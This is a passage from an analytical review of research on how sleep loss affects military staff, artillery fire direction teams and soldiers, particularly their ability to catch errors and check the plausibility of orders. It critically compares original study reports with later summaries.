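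The experiment shows that a tired duty officer will probably get through fewer messages and miss more signals that last only a limited time. It provides much less evidence about how many wrong statements such an officer would let through. Nobody planted errors in the messages, and the students were asked only to understand and file them. A student could have quickly processed a message about an impossible river crossing and answered every question on it correctly without noticing that the crossing was impossible.

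### Continuous work and occasional tests

Angus and Heslegrave's main argument is that most earlier experiments underestimated the effects of sleep loss on a busy headquarters, because the experimenters tested people only every hour or two, or even once a day, and gave them fairly easy work in between. A tired person can often rally for a short test, particularly when it is obviously a test, but has less energy to do so after thinking hard all night.

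To support this, Angus and Heslegrave compare their results with those of two other military laboratories. On reaction time, U.S. Navy sailors still scored about 90% of their rested level after one night and 79% during the second. British infantrymen scored 71% and 35% on logical reasoning, and their encoding scores did not change until the second night, when they fell to about half. The students did worse on all of these tests. On vigilance, however, the sailors fell slightly further than the students, to 60% and 35%, which Angus and Heslegrave attribute to the sailors' test lasting 50 minutes instead of 30.

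The studies differed in much more than how continuously people worked. In the sailors' reaction test, as Naitoh describes it in *Circadian Cycles and Restorative Power of Naps*, four buttons were arranged in the same way as four lights, and a sailor only had to press the button that matched the light. The students saw the name of one of four brigades and had to remember which key stood for it. This extra step could explain some of their larger loss in performance. The sailors also took their vigilance test lying in bed in a soundproof room, which would make almost anyone drowsy, so the vigilance comparison is weak evidence either way.

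The British soldiers were ten trained infantrymen who took tests three times a day during a winter field exercise. Angus and Heslegrave cite Haslam's *Sleep loss, recovery sleep, and military performance* (1982) for them. *The Military Performance of Soldiers in Continuous Operations*, Haslam's earlier account of what appears to be the same exercise, gives an average reasoning score of 35% on the third day without scheduled sleep, and Belenky and colleagues place that score at 72 hours. If the later date is right, the soldiers took about a day longer than the students to reach a similar level, and the gap between the groups is wider than the Canadian comparison suggests.

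Continuous work did not necessarily cause the wider gap. The soldiers were experienced in their job and had comrades around them, while the students worked alone with material they had first seen the day before. In the British exercise, the soldiers reasoned better at 0100 than at 1300, the opposite of what the body clock would predict. Haslam thinks this was probably because they had just spent three or four hours in a warm, dry building. If so, a few comfortable hours before a test can hide much of the effect of sleep loss, which does fit the Canadian argument well.

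An even larger contrast comes from *Measuring the effects upon cognitive abilities of sleep loss during continuous operations*, in which people took standard tests after an exercise that deprived them of two nights' sleep. Their scores fell on tests that required visual scanning or new ideas, or that heavily penalized lapses of attention, but not on tests of logical thought. The Canadian students, by comparison, lost about three-quarters of their reasoning output after two nights. However, the two studies used different reasoning tests, and Vrijkotte, Roelands and colleagues (2016) warn in *Sustained military operations and cognitive performance* that differences in the tests and in the stresses people were under make the size of such losses hard to establish.

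Better evidence comes from comparing the same people on the same tests within the Canadian experiment. In *The effects of task duration and work-session location on performance degradation*, Heslegrave and Angus (1985) compared one-minute tests taken straight after a break with identical tests taken in the middle of a session of message work. Once the effects of sleep loss had begun to appear, the students gave fewer correct answers mid-session on tests of reaction time, reasoning and both kinds of subtraction. They also reported feeling worse mid-session.

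The researchers offer three explanations. The break may have restored the students a little, the messages may have tired them, or a test that follows a break may stand out as a test and prompt more effort than one in the middle of other work. The results do not show which is right, although one detail suggests that effort may have mattered. Correct answers declined over the first four tests of a session and rose somewhat on the fifth, the last before a break. By then the students had been through the same timetable several times and may have known that a rest was coming.

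Which explanation is right matters because a headquarters should provide more breaks if they restore people. Belenky and colleagues conclude that rest without sleep slows the decline, but in the same review they list brief rests among the remedies that made no material difference in the Canadian work. Both statements may be true at different times. The gap between how the students felt after a break and how they felt during work was widest on the second day. It narrowed on the second night, when Angus and Heslegrave wrote that breaks seemed to do little to revive them.

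If people simply try harder when they know someone is testing them, a commander may also have trouble judging from a briefing how well an officer has been working. An officer who gives a crisp briefing at 0600, after coffee and ten minutes away from the desk, may have been working much less well at 0540. The experiment did not include briefings, but they are more like the tests that understated the students' impairment than the ones that revealed it.

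The one-minute tests were as sensitive to sleep loss as the ten-minute versions. This was unexpected, because experimenters had long believed that a test must last at least five or ten minutes, and preferably half an hour or more, to detect one lost night. Consistent with that belief, Babkoff and colleagues found in the Walter Reed experiment that performance slowed proportionally more on long tests than on short ones. Heslegrave and Angus suggest that people with an easy schedule can mask their impairment for the first few minutes of a test with a burst of effort, but that people under constant load cannot. If they are right, an officer in the middle of a busy night might do even a single quick check worse than when rested.

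A stronger test of their argument would include a second group who stayed awake just as long but had much less to do. Without one, it is impossible to know how much of the fall to 37% came from lost sleep and how much from two days of almost unbroken mental work. This may not matter much to a commander, since a staff in a crisis faces both at once. But the Canadian percentages should not be applied to an officer who has been awake for 48 hours and spent half of them waiting.

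### Soldiers with command software

Thirty years later, Delfabbro, Fidock and colleagues (2015) found a milder version of the same pattern in military participants. In *The Effect of Accumulated Sleep Loss on Usability*, 13 people went one night without sleep and then slept five hours on each of the next two nights. In four sessions, they carried out tasks on an emulator of digital command and control software, the kind of system that has replaced pins and card boxes.

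The researchers measured efficiency, effectiveness and user satisfaction. In usability research, effectiveness usually means how completely and accurately people achieve their goals, and efficiency means how much time or effort it takes them. Efficiency fell significantly as sleep loss accumulated, but effectiveness and satisfaction did not change.

This is some evidence that the Canadian pattern was not limited to students with a day's training. People with military experience, using more modern equipment, also became less efficient but still completed their tasks. However, their sleep loss was less severe than the students' on the second night, and with 13 people the experiment could easily have missed a modest decline in effectiveness. Completing a task correctly in the software is also different from noticing that the information in it is wrong.

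Because satisfaction with the system did not change, complaints about it would not have alerted anyone to the slower work. Efficiency improved slightly after the second five-hour night but did not return to its starting level.

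## The American study of artillery fire direction teams

The Canadian students worked alone, so they had no colleague to catch their mistakes. In 1977 three American military laboratories studied four trained artillery teams whose members had set procedures for checking one another's work. Walter Reed researchers later claimed, based on the study, that tired teams stopped questioning calls to fire on a hospital.

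### What a fire direction centre does

Artillery crews usually fire at targets they cannot see. An observer nearer the enemy radios a target's location to a fire direction centre, where a small team works out which way to point the guns, how far to raise the barrels and how much propellant to load. In *Artillery Teams in Simulated Sustained Combat* (1981), Banderet, Stokes and colleagues describe the manual version of this work, which dates from the First World War and has evolved to keep errors rare under bad conditions.

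Each team in the study had five men. The radio operator wrote down each message, read it back and decoded it. Two chart operators plotted the target on separate charts and measured its distance and direction, and one of them also worked out a correction for the difference in height between the guns and the target. A sergeant, whose job title was "computer", turned these measurements into settings for the guns and added corrections for factors such as the weather. The fire direction officer supervised, double-checked the charts and made sure the target was not in a restricted area.

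Two of these steps are good checks on numbers. Reading a message back catches a digit the operator misheard. Comparing the two charts catches a plotting mistake, because two men plotting separately are unlikely to make the same one.

Neither step catches an observer's mistake about the location. If he sends the grid reference of a village instead of an enemy position, the operator reads it back correctly, the charts agree and the guns hit the village. The chart operators need only a gridded sheet to measure distances and angles, so a team can calculate correct settings without knowing what is at the target. To find out, someone has to look at the situation map, whose overlay shows unit positions and restricted areas. This plausibility check works only if the overlay is up to date.

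### Four teams in a tent

The U.S. Army Research Institute of Environmental Medicine put up a tent inside a climate-controlled chamber in Natick, Massachusetts, and equipped it as a fire direction centre. The four five-man teams, all volunteers aged 18 to 24 from the 82nd Airborne Division, used charts and slide rules rather than digital computers. Role players in another room read the parts of observers, gun crews and higher headquarters from a script. According to *A War For Science* (Stokes and Banderet, 1978), in an average 24 hours a team had to prepare data for 400 targets in advance, handle 100 changes of priority, take in eight sets of new ballistic settings, move the battery four times and answer numerous calls for immediate fire.

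The difference between immediate missions and preplanned targets is central to the results. In an immediate mission, an observer wanted fire on a new target straight away. Preplanned targets arrived as coded lists, and the team was meant to calculate the settings when it had time and pass them to the guns. An observer might call for fire on one of these targets about 15 minutes later, or longer, and expect it within seconds.

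Role players complained when fire came late or when the settings were wrong by more than about 30 mils, but not when a team failed to prepare a target. (A mil is 1/6,400 of a circle, and a gun aimed one mil to the side misses by about a metre per kilometre of range.)

The researchers told Teams 1 and 4 that their single challenge could last 86 hours, which was longer than the researchers thought people could do such work without sleep. Teams 2 and 3 faced two 38-hour challenges, with 34 hours of rest between them. No one could arrange shifts or leave to sleep. Every challenge began at 0700, two hours after the men woke, and consisted of equivalent six-hour blocks, as in the Canadian experiment.

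Team 1 stopped after 48 hours, when a very sleepy chart operator quit and the officer withdrew the whole team. Team 4, the least experienced, stopped after 45 hours, at 0400. Teams 2 and 3 finished both challenges, although one of Team 3's chart operators left six hours into the second and the other four men continued without a replacement. Because Teams 1 and 4 gave up during the circadian low or soon after it, Banderet and colleagues warn against treating 48 hours as a true limit.

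### Accurate fire and unfinished preparation

On immediate missions, the settings generally stayed accurate until the end, but the teams took longer to produce them. Banderet, Stokes and colleagues report in a 1980 conference paper, *Simulated, Sustained-Combat Operations in the Field Artillery Fire Direction Center (FDC)*, that the small shifts an observer asks for after the first rounds took about 30 seconds at first. Three of the four teams later took over 35% longer. Video recordings showed the men working more slowly and relying more on their double-checks.

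All four teams were less accurate on preplanned targets than on immediate missions, and Teams 1 and 4 became less accurate on preplanned targets as the hours passed. More and more of their errors were 7 to 14 mils, enough to put a shell roughly 35 to 70 metres to one side at a range of five kilometres. Usually someone had left out a correction factor, often deliberately, to save time.

The teams also became slower to respond to calls for fire on preplanned targets. At first, the guns typically had their settings 8 to 10 seconds after a call. After 42 hours, Team 1 took more than five times as long. When several demands coincided late in its second night, its median time exceeded 300 seconds, although artillery doctrine required less than 20. The men had not prepared the targets in advance, so they had to start calculating when the call came.

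The table shows the percentage of each preparation task that the teams never completed in the first 36 hours:

| Team | Planned challenge | New preplanned targets | Changes of priority | Revisions after a move | Updated corrections | All preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 hours | 4 | 8 | 4 | 100 | 21 |
| 2 | 38 hours, twice | 2 | 5 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 38 hours, twice | 9 | 10 | 0 | 36 | 12 |
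| 4 | 86 hours | 9 | 27 | 28 | 86 | 30 |

Teams 2 and 3 did much better than Teams 1 and 4 after the same time awake. Banderet and colleagues suspect that the prospect of 86 hours wore Teams 1 and 4 down early, but these teams were also less skilled at the start. With only two teams in each condition, nobody can separate the two explanations.

The better teams' results are encouraging. Banderet and colleagues conclude that a well-trained team can work effectively under a heavy load for 38 hours without sleep if its members start rested and conditions are mild. Many of the measures did not change. The researchers attribute this partly to things that laboratory tests usually leave out, such as feedback, double-checks and the chance to ask a sender to repeat a message. The Canadian students had little of this help, which may be one reason their performance declined so steeply.

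A long break did not guarantee rest. Four of Team 2's five men slept badly before their second challenge, and the team then missed 11% of priority changes, compared with 5% in its first.

### Errors that got past the team

In the 1980 paper, Banderet and colleagues write that Teams 1 and 4 made errors that "endangered" simulated friendly troops. In the 1981 report, they mention such errors only for Team 1, in the eight hours before it withdrew. Errors of 30 mils or more became more frequent only in Team 1, between 24 and 48 hours. Across the four teams, the many causes of errors this large included copying or plotting coordinates wrongly, reversing digits, naming the wrong propellant charge and sending the settings for a different target.

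The researchers thought the officer and the sergeant could reasonably be expected to notice such large errors. A setting far out of line with the last one should look odd even to someone who hasn't recalculated it. The researchers thought a missed error might indicate a lapse in memory, perception or higher thinking. Only Team 1 got worse at catching these errors, though, so the finding is weak evidence about tired teams in general.

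The two-chart check kept working in Team 4, but it took more and more time. One chart operator's share of inaccurate plots rose from 8% to 36%, while his colleague remained more precise throughout. If we assume for simplicity that the colleague was always right, the charts would disagree on 4 targets out of 50 at first and on 18 by the end. Each disagreement occupied both chart operators and the officer while the sergeant waited. The check therefore took the most time when the team was slowest, and the officer settling the disagreements was also responsible for restricted areas.

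### Work that nobody was waiting for

About two and a half hours into each block, the sergeant was supposed to apply new weather corrections to 12 targets that the team had already prepared, a task Banderet and colleagues call "updating". He did it alone, nobody asked whether he had done it, and skipping it caused an error of only 3 to 10 mils. In the first 36 hours, all four teams left updating undone more often than any other preparation task.

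Sleep loss cannot be the whole explanation, because Team 1 did no updating in that time and Team 4 gave it up after a token effort early on. Both teams were still fairly fresh, so the workload and the lack of consequences were apparently enough to make them neglect it. In Team 3, however, updating got worse after 18 hours in both challenges, and Team 2 had particular trouble with it between 24 and 30 hours into its second challenge. Tiredness seems to have made teams even more likely to neglect the task.

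Position reports provide better evidence of an effect of tiredness. These were coded messages about where friendly units had moved, and ignoring them also had few consequences. Team 4's radio operator left about 30% of them undecoded at the beginning and about 80% by the end. Over the same hours, he kept decoding almost every preplanned target and passing it to the chart operators. He could still decode messages when other men needed the result, but he did so less and less for the map. This is only one man, but his skill, his tiredness and the type of work were the same for both kinds of message.

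Some of the neglected tasks took almost no effort. When a role player gave a target priority, the sergeant often needed only to announce its number to the guns, which already had the settings. This was true of 96% of the priority changes that Team 3's sergeant missed and 67% of those Team 4's missed. Three of the four sergeants still missed more of them as time went on. The researchers suspect that men who were busy catching up didn't hear the message or forgot it. A night-shift officer working through a backlog could miss the one-line fuel correction in the same way.

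The researchers also analysed what three of the teams talked about during two quiet spells in each block. Team 2 mostly rested and chatted. Teams 1 and 4 spent more and more of these spells on formal task messages, starting before their backlogs grew substantially. After 24 to 30 hours, the formal messages became less frequent although the backlogs were still growing, and the men sometimes caused confusion by departing from standard procedure. If a staff starts working through its breaks, this might therefore warn a supervisor of problems while its output still looks normal.

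### The call for fire on a hospital

Belenky and colleagues make a much stronger claim about judgment in their 1994 chapter. They write that a team asked to fire on a target such as a hospital would at first check its situation map, recognise the target and query the order. After about 24 hours the teams stopped updating the map, and from then on they fired without hesitation, whatever the target. If that happened, it would be direct evidence that tired soldiers can stop checking whether an order is plausible while still calculating accurately.

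Belenky and colleagues cite the 1981 report, but Banderet and colleagues describe no such episode in it or in the 1980 paper. They also give no figures for how often teams questioned improper targets or fired on them. The closest passage is about Team 4's officer, who double-checked charts and "showed concern for clearance of targets in restricted areas" until he agreed with his sergeant that the men had had enough. If anything, this suggests the opposite, since the officer of the least experienced team was apparently still thinking about forbidden targets until the team withdrew. But it is an impression of one officer's behaviour, unsupported by any score.

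The hospital story may still be true. Stokes and Banderet wrote in 1978 that the overlay included restricted areas and that the researchers could assess judgment by having teams apply rules of engagement. The script also included occasional nonstandard missions designed to draw special responses, and a call for fire on a hospital would fit well among them. The researchers did not match these missions for difficulty, so results would have been hard to compare from one hour to the next. That might explain why none appeared.

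Belenky worked at Walter Reed, whose staff helped design and run the study. The 1980 paper contains only selected data from the Natick institute, and the 1981 report adds only selected data from the Navy's laboratory. The Walter Reed team may therefore have relied on unpublished records or on the memories of people who were there.

The hospital may also have begun as an illustration, though nothing published settles the question. In their 1987 review, Belenky and colleagues described the same study without mentioning a hospital. They wrote that the situation maps fell out of date and that targets "became simply grid coordinates", which is the same idea in abstract form. When they mentioned the hospital seven years later, they did not say which teams received such calls, how many calls there were or at what hour the teams stopped objecting. Without a count or a source, the story should not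 be used to estimate how often, or how soon, tired staffs stop questioning bad orders.

### Other differences between the accounts

The two later summaries also differ from the original reports on points that anyone can check:

| | 1980 and 1981 reports by Banderet and colleagues | 1987 review by Belenky and colleagues | 1994 chapter by Belenky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two teams stopped after 45 and 48 hours; two finished both 38-hour challenges | All teams withdrew by 48 hours | 36 hours |
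| Accuracy | Held on immediate missions; fell on preplanned targets in two teams | More errors over time, but teams generally still effective | Unimpaired throughout |
| Preplanned targets | Two teams fell far behind; two completed most of the work | Much of the work never completed after 36 hours | Teams stopped calculating them promptly after about 24 hours |
| Situation map | No direct measure; one team left more and more position reports undecoded | Not kept up towards the end | Not kept up after about 24 hours |

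"Unimpaired" fairly describes the immediate missions, apart from the loss of speed, but it is wrong for preplanned targets, on which Teams 1 and 4 sent out increasingly inaccurate settings. In the original results, tired men's calculations also suffered whenever they had to hurry, whereas the 1994 version suggests that such men calculate perfectly and lose only their judgment.

Both summaries also overlook differences between the four teams. Team 2 left only 2% of its new preplanned targets unfinished in the first 36 hours and typically prepared them in about a quarter of the time the others took. Team 2 also fits poorly with the 1987 review's statement that teams with good leadership and cohesion performed better, because Banderet and colleagues describe high tension between its officer and his four men, which persisted after the study.

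### Checking against an outdated map

Even without the hospital, the study supports the more modest conclusion that people under pressure keep answering calls that somebody is waiting for and neglect background work, including keeping the map current. Plausibility checks depend on that work, because an officer who checks an outdated map as carefully as ever will still approve things they would reject if the map were current.

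Suppose twenty friendly units change position during a shift, and the officer notices 90% of the conflicts between targets and the positions on the map. With 30% of position reports undecoded, as in Team 4 at the beginning, the map shows 14 of the 20 units in their new places, and the officer stops about 63% of the calls for fire that would hit one of these 20 units. With 80% undecoded, the map shows only four in their new places, and he stops about 18%. He also raises more false alarms, because he objects to fire on places that units have already left.

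These numbers are invented, except for the shares of undecoded reports, but they show that a checker can get much worse at catching errors without becoming less careful. A measurement of d′ would show that the officer had lost much of his ability to tell good targets from bad. Telling him to speak up or letting him nap would not help until someone updated the map.

An outdated map does less harm to checks on things that don't move. The village bridge in the fuel estimate is on the printed map, so an officer who thought to look could catch that error even with last week's map. But if nobody enters the third battalion's new fuel requirement in the running estimate, everyone who later compares a total with that estimate will be using the old figure, and the wrong total will appear to be right. Number checks therefore depend on this background work too.

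Running estimates have most of the features of the tasks that the artillery teams neglected. At night, one person may be keeping each estimate, nobody is waiting for most of the entries, and a missing entry does no visible harm until someone needs it. A commander who gets quick, confident answers at 0400 learns little about whether the estimate behind them is current, and would learn more by asking when the officer made the last entry.

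It is unclear whether tired people also stop consulting an up-to-date map. Belenky and colleagues blame the outdated map, and their chapter also describes a 1991 friendly-fire incident in which crews aimed well but had lost track of where their own side was. But an officer might also have an accurate map and not think to check it, a possibility that laboratory tests of updating address more directly. The artillery researchers could have separated the two failures by giving a tired team a newly drawn overlay and then calling for fire on a restricted area, but they report no such trial.

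## Sleep and judgment in field exercises and combat

The American artillery teams worked in a climate-controlled chamber, and none lasted beyond 48 hours. In the 1970s, Britain's Army Personnel Research Establishment ran two outdoor exercises in which infantrymen held defensive positions for nine days. Field exercises like these, and interviews with soldiers after combat, are closer to real operations than laboratory studies, but they measure judgment much less precisely.

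### Three platoons on the moors

In the first exercise, Early Call I, 68 men of the Parachute Regiment dug trenches, laid mines, patrolled and stood sentry on moorland in the north of England. It was summer, but the weather was mostly cold, wet and windy. Haslam assigned one platoon no sleep for nine days, another an hour and a half a night, and the third three hours a night. All three slept six hours a night in control periods before and after.

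In their 1987 review, Belenky and colleagues report that officers judged the first platoon ineffective after three nights, the second ineffective after six days and the third effective for all nine. Haslam concludes more narrowly that experienced observers thought the platoons did their physical tasks acceptably for three, six and nine days respectively. Performance on tasks that required thought or vigilance fell to about half the control level within four days, and scores on the mental tests mostly did not differ between the platoons.

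| Scheduled sleep a night | Finished all nine days | Physical tasks acceptable for | Mental tests taken at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 3 days | 0200 |
| 1.5 hours | 48% | 6 days | 0400, half an hour after waking |
| 3 hours | 91% | 9 days | 0530, half an hour after waking |

So the officers could rate the platoon that slept three hours a night as effective throughout, even while it did badly on map plotting, coding and reasoning. A commander who read only the officers' rating might conclude that three hours is enough for headquarters staff, but the officers were judging how well soldiers dug and marched.

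The timing of the mental tests also makes the results hard to interpret. The two platoons that slept were tested soon after waking and closer to the circadian low than the platoon that did not sleep, which could have hidden much of the benefit of sleep. The men took their control tests in the daytime, so some of the fall to 50% must be due to the time of day rather than lost sleep.

The 1987 reviewers credit the leader of the 1.5-hour platoon, a veteran of fighting in Malaysia, with keeping so many of his men going, but say his platoon still performed worse than the indifferently led three-hour platoon. On the mental tests, Haslam found that the 1.5-hour platoon did slightly better than the three-hour platoon, though the difference was not statistically significant. She suspected that the 1.5-hour platoon was the most motivated because it had the most interesting challenge. With only one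 platoon on each schedule, nobody can separate the effects of sleep, leadership and motivation.

### What the observers could see

Ninety military observers watched the platoons in three shifts of thirty, and ten more ran the firing range. They, the company commander and the soldiers themselves rated qualities such as alertness, effort, morale and effectiveness. Manning (1985), in *Human Factors in Sustaining High Rates of Artillery Fire*, lists the military tasks they assessed as shooting, weapon handling, digging, marching and patrolling, all of which an observer can see a man do or fail to do. The observers also had to keep the men awake, so they knew how much sleep each platoon was supposed to get, and this may have influenced their ratings.

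A sleep-deprived platoon can look effective while making a serious mistake. Manning mentions one that kept up its marching speed across country "to their ultimate detriment", because its leader could no longer read his map properly. An observer rating the march would have found little to criticise until the platoon failed to arrive. Similarly, a commander who checked only the timing and format of a fuel estimate would not notice that it named the wrong bridge.

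This is a single anecdote, though, and Manning adds that map reading declined far less in the formal tests than reasoning or coding did. The leader may have been unusually tired, or reading a map on the move in bad weather may be harder than plotting points in a tent.

Withdrawals are also an imperfect measure of effectiveness. The platoon allowed no sleep withdrew almost all at once on the fourth day, after heavy rain. Its commander had already dropped out, so the others could leave without losing face, and the men believed they had just passed 100 hours awake. They had in fact slept some. Brain recordings from a few of the men showed that unscheduled sleep increased as the days went by, despite the observers' efforts to prevent it.

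Shooting provided a better measure of attention. In one test the men fired five rounds at a fixed card in their own time, and their shots landed as close together as ever. In the other they watched for 20 minutes while nine targets popped up for five seconds each, ten seconds to seven minutes apart. They hit fewer of these, and afterwards said that their eyes had wandered from where the targets appeared. By the ninth day, the three-hour platoon hit 37% of the targets and the 1.5-hour platoon 28%.

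The size of this loss without any sleep is uncertain. In the second exercise, hits fell by 20% from a rested level of 68% of targets. Belenky and colleagues write in their 1994 chapter that after 90 hours awake, such shooting drops below 10% of its rested level. They cite a later publication by Haslam and Abraham, which may describe a different trial. Even so, the two figures are too far apart to use either as a general rule.

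American exercises had similarly mixed results. The 1987 review describes 20 tank crews who went 48 hours without sleep and still communicated, drove, fired and maintained their tanks without serious loss. But they took longer to spot targets and missed more of them. In another study, six helicopter pilots flew 11.5 hours a day for five days on 3.5 hours of sleep a night, and a second group flew a simulator on about four. All 12 completed the five days. But by the fourth day, pilots at the controls occasionally forgot a safety or communication check, or missed a turn on a route they knew well. Their flying remained acceptable, so counting completed missions would not have revealed these omissions.

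### Four hours of sleep a night

Haslam's second exercise, Early Call II, tested how much a little sleep can restore performance. On the third day without scheduled sleep, the ten infantrymen's reasoning scores fell to 35%. They then slept from 0145 to 0545 on each of the next six nights.

| Share of control score | Third day without sleep | After one four-hour sleep | After three | Last three days | At 0545, just after waking |
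|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 35% | 60% | 80% | 83% | 35% |
| Decoding | 50% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 66% |

This recovery is large but smaller than it appears, because the first column averages tests at 1300, 0100 and 0545, while the next three leave out the 0545 session, which was by far the worst. With that session included, the reasoning average after three short nights is about 65% instead of 80%.

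At 0545 at the end of the exercise, the men reasoned no better than they had, on average, after three days without sleep. Most could not start the reasoning test within five minutes of waking. Haslam attributes this partly to the hour and partly to sleep inertia, the poor performance that follows waking, and notes that the men had no emergency to rouse them. An officer who gets up at 0545 to check an order for a 0600 briefing may therefore be unable to check it properly, but will probably do much better by lunchtime.

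Motivation also affected the scores. The men's shooting improved on the third day without sleep, when an important visitor came to the range. A visiting general may therefore see a unit at its most alert. The men's mood was worst two days later, after two nights with sleep, when they learned that their washing facilities were getting worse. Haslam comments that taking a privilege away from tired soldiers can lower their mood far more than the sleep loss itself.

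### Who sleeps least

The people who check plans tend to sleep less than those who carry them out. In their 1994 chapter, Belenky and colleagues report how much soldiers slept at the U.S. Army's National Training Center in the Californian desert, where battalion-sized forces fight mock battles for 14 days. Members of squads and vehicle crews averaged seven to eight hours a night, while people at battalion and brigade level averaged little more than four. In Walter Reed's week-long study of restricted sleep, lapses rose even among people who had five hours in bed.

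According to Belenky and colleagues, junior soldiers got better as the exercise went on, but senior people were "droning" by the end. The word comes from Ranger School, a 58-day infantry course where students averaged 3.2 hours of sleep a night in one study and 3.6 in another. A droning student can put one foot in front of the other and respond if challenged, but has trouble grasping the situation or acting without being told. An officer in this state might recheck a total when asked but never think to question the bridge. However, the chapter contains no scores for either group, and crews who repeat the same drills for two weeks should improve anyway.

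Workload explains only some of the difference in sleep. In 1978 Belenky accompanied an American artillery battalion on a large exercise in Germany, and Manning quotes his observations. The pace was slow, but senior officers and sergeants stayed awake, often with little to do, until their juniors had finished their delegated tasks. Manning blames a belief among commanders that sleep is for lesser men and that going without it shows superiority. Belenky feared that such leaders would have little in reserve for the greater demands of combat.

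The four hours of sleep may also be less restful if officers take them in the command post. Commanders told the Walter Reed researchers that they had slept for four hours and woken feeling no better, and they had often slept in a corner of the command post. The researchers suspect that radios and voices kept disturbing their sleep without fully waking them. They cite an experiment by Bonnet in which people who heard tones every two or three minutes slept for nearly the normal total time but got no benefit from it the next day, even when the tones caused only a change in brain waves.

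Officers returning from Iraq and Afghanistan described similar hours. Miller, Shattuck and Matsangas (2011), in *Sleep and Fatigue Issues in Continuous Operations*, surveyed officers on an infantry course at Fort Benning, Georgia, and analysed 46 replies, mostly from captains. The officers recalled sleeping 3.9 hours a day when operations were intense, 6.0 when they were moderate and 7.8 when they were light. They rated nearly half of their deployment as intense. Their average, weighted by the time spent at each pace, was about 5.4 hours a day.

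Nearly 70% of the officers thought their superiors slept less than they needed, compared with 55% who said this of themselves and 47% who said it of their subordinates. This fits the pattern at the training center, but the officers could only guess how much their superiors slept. About 80% said nobody had briefed them on a sleep plan during the deployment, although Army policy required one. Miller and colleagues surveyed the officers who happened to be on the course, so the percentages may not hold for the whole Army.

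More recently, an official in the U.S. Army's *Fighting Fatigue* also says, without giving numbers, that leaders at training-center rotations sleep less the higher they are in the hierarchy. Good and colleagues noted in 2019 that most military research on sleep and next-day performance relied on self-reports or on measurements taken either once or before and after a deployment.

In the Center for Deployment Psychology's *Let's Talk About Insufficient Sleep*, the neuroscientist Tracy Jill Doty warns that the sleep people report can differ wildly from the sleep they get. Her group has more than 2,000 actigraphs, wearable devices that estimate sleep from movement, and was analysing recordings from the field when she spoke. Researchers could sort such recordings by staff job and shift to find out whether the people checking estimates at 0400 sleep as little as the older figures suggest.

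### Friendly fire in the 1991 Gulf War

The most detailed combat case in this literature comes from the 1991 ground war against Iraq. Belenky debriefed soldiers involved in friendly-fire incidents and describes one of the incidents in the 1994 chapter. Unlike the story of the artillery teams and the hospital, this account comes from the person who did the interviews.

A platoon of six Bradleys (tracked armoured vehicles that carry infantry and a cannon) had been operating for more than 48 hours. At dusk it received orders to halt and form a screen line, a row of vehicles whose crews watch for the enemy. Other Bradley platoons were to its left and right, and American tanks were some distance behind. The platoon did not expect to move again until morning.

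At about 0100, crews saw hot spots in their thermal sights moving towards the line. They watched until the hot spots ran into the line and turned out to be six Iraqi armoured personnel carriers. The Iraqis were still driving in column, so they were probably as surprised as the Americans. In the firefight, the Americans destroyed all six vehicles and killed everyone in them. They also lost two Bradleys, whose crews escaped unhurt. Investigators later established that American fire had hit both.

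Belenky reconstructed how this happened. The Iraqi column had approached from the front and right and met the line at an angle, near the two Bradleys on the far left. Those two began manoeuvring around the first two Iraqi vehicles, which were already burning. One or two Bradleys at the right-hand end mistook the manoeuvring Bradleys for Iraqis and fired. The gunners were shooting along their own line but believed they were still shooting forwards.

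The crews on the right could still aim at a target and hit it, and they still followed a sensible rule, which Belenky gives as "if it's in front of us it dies". But they had lost their sense of where the front was. This is like a staff officer calculating correctly from a wrong starting point. They could not have seen the mistake through their sights. To catch it, they needed to remember that two of their own vehicles were in that direction.

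The hour before the firefight is just as relevant to error checking. The crews were vigilant enough to notice the hot spots, but nobody acted on them. Vehicles were approaching a halted line in the middle of the night, which should have prompted someone to ask whose they were. Belenky debriefed the soldiers soon afterwards but could not find out why nobody did anything. They may not have realized that the movement was odd, or they may have realized it and assumed that somebody else was dealing with it.

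Sleep loss may have contributed to both failures, but one debriefing cannot establish that it caused them. Nobody measured the crews' sleep. They told Belenky it had been brief and broken, but people trying to explain why they fired on their comrades may remember being more tired than they were. There was also no rested platoon in the same position for comparison. Well-rested gunners might have made the same mistake at night, in a sudden fight at close range, with friendly and enemy vehicles mixed together among the fires. Belenky writes only that the incident is "consistent with" the known effects of sleep deprivation.

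### Mistakes that deployed soldiers report

In *The impact of insufficient sleep on combat mission performance*, Lopresti, Anderson and colleagues (2016) studied American soldiers in Afghanistan. Gibbons, McManus and colleagues (2025), in *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage*, describe that study as an anonymous survey of 679 soldiers and write that insufficient sleep "significantly increased the risk of accidents and mistakes".

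That wording implies a cause, which an anonymous survey cannot establish. A week of hard missions leaves less time for sleep and creates more opportunities for mistakes, so sleep loss and mistakes would occur together even if tiredness did no harm. Soldiers who remember a mistake may also blame it on lack of sleep in hindsight. The link is still worth taking seriously because it fits the laboratory findings and comes from people on real operations.

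Surveys also miss the mistakes that soldiers don't know they made. If a rested clerk makes 10 errors in a month and discovers eight, while a tired clerk makes 16 and discovers eight, both will report eight, even though the tired clerk let eight errors through and the rested one only two. Surveys could therefore underestimate how much sleep loss harms people whose job is catching errors, even while they overstate the part sleep plays in the mistakes soldiers remember.

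### Norwegian cadets

Norway's defence research establishment has tested future officers more directly, following army cadets through a punishing combat course since the early 1970s. Manning describes a study of 44 cadets during five days with little or no organised sleep. Each morning they took physical and mental tests. In one, they had two minutes to memorise a standard military message and wrote it down an hour later, after strenuous exercise. Scores on this test and on a coding test fell to 65% of their level before the course. The tightness of their shooting worsened by only 10%, and not until the third day.

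Remembering a message for an hour is close to what a night-shift officer has to do. But the cadets were also burning 8,000 to 10,000 kilocalories a day. *Historisk gjennomgang av studier utført av FFI på Krigsskolens stridskurs*, the establishment's review of the course, lists hard exertion, lack of food and sleep loss among the course's strains. A staff officer who is tired but well fed and sitting down might forget less than the cadets did.

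The Norwegian experiment that most resembled a plausibility check used a ship simulator. Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik (2013), in *The impact of partial sleep deprivation on military naval officers' ability*, tested 62 first-year naval cadets twice, once rested and once after five days of sleeping two and a half hours a day on average. Half did the rested session first. Each time, the cadets heard a mission and intelligence briefing and had 20 minutes to plan in squads. Just before the operation began, each cadet had ten minutes to write down every tactical and moral problem that might arise. Typical answers were about reaching the target area undetected and telling the enemy apart from local people.

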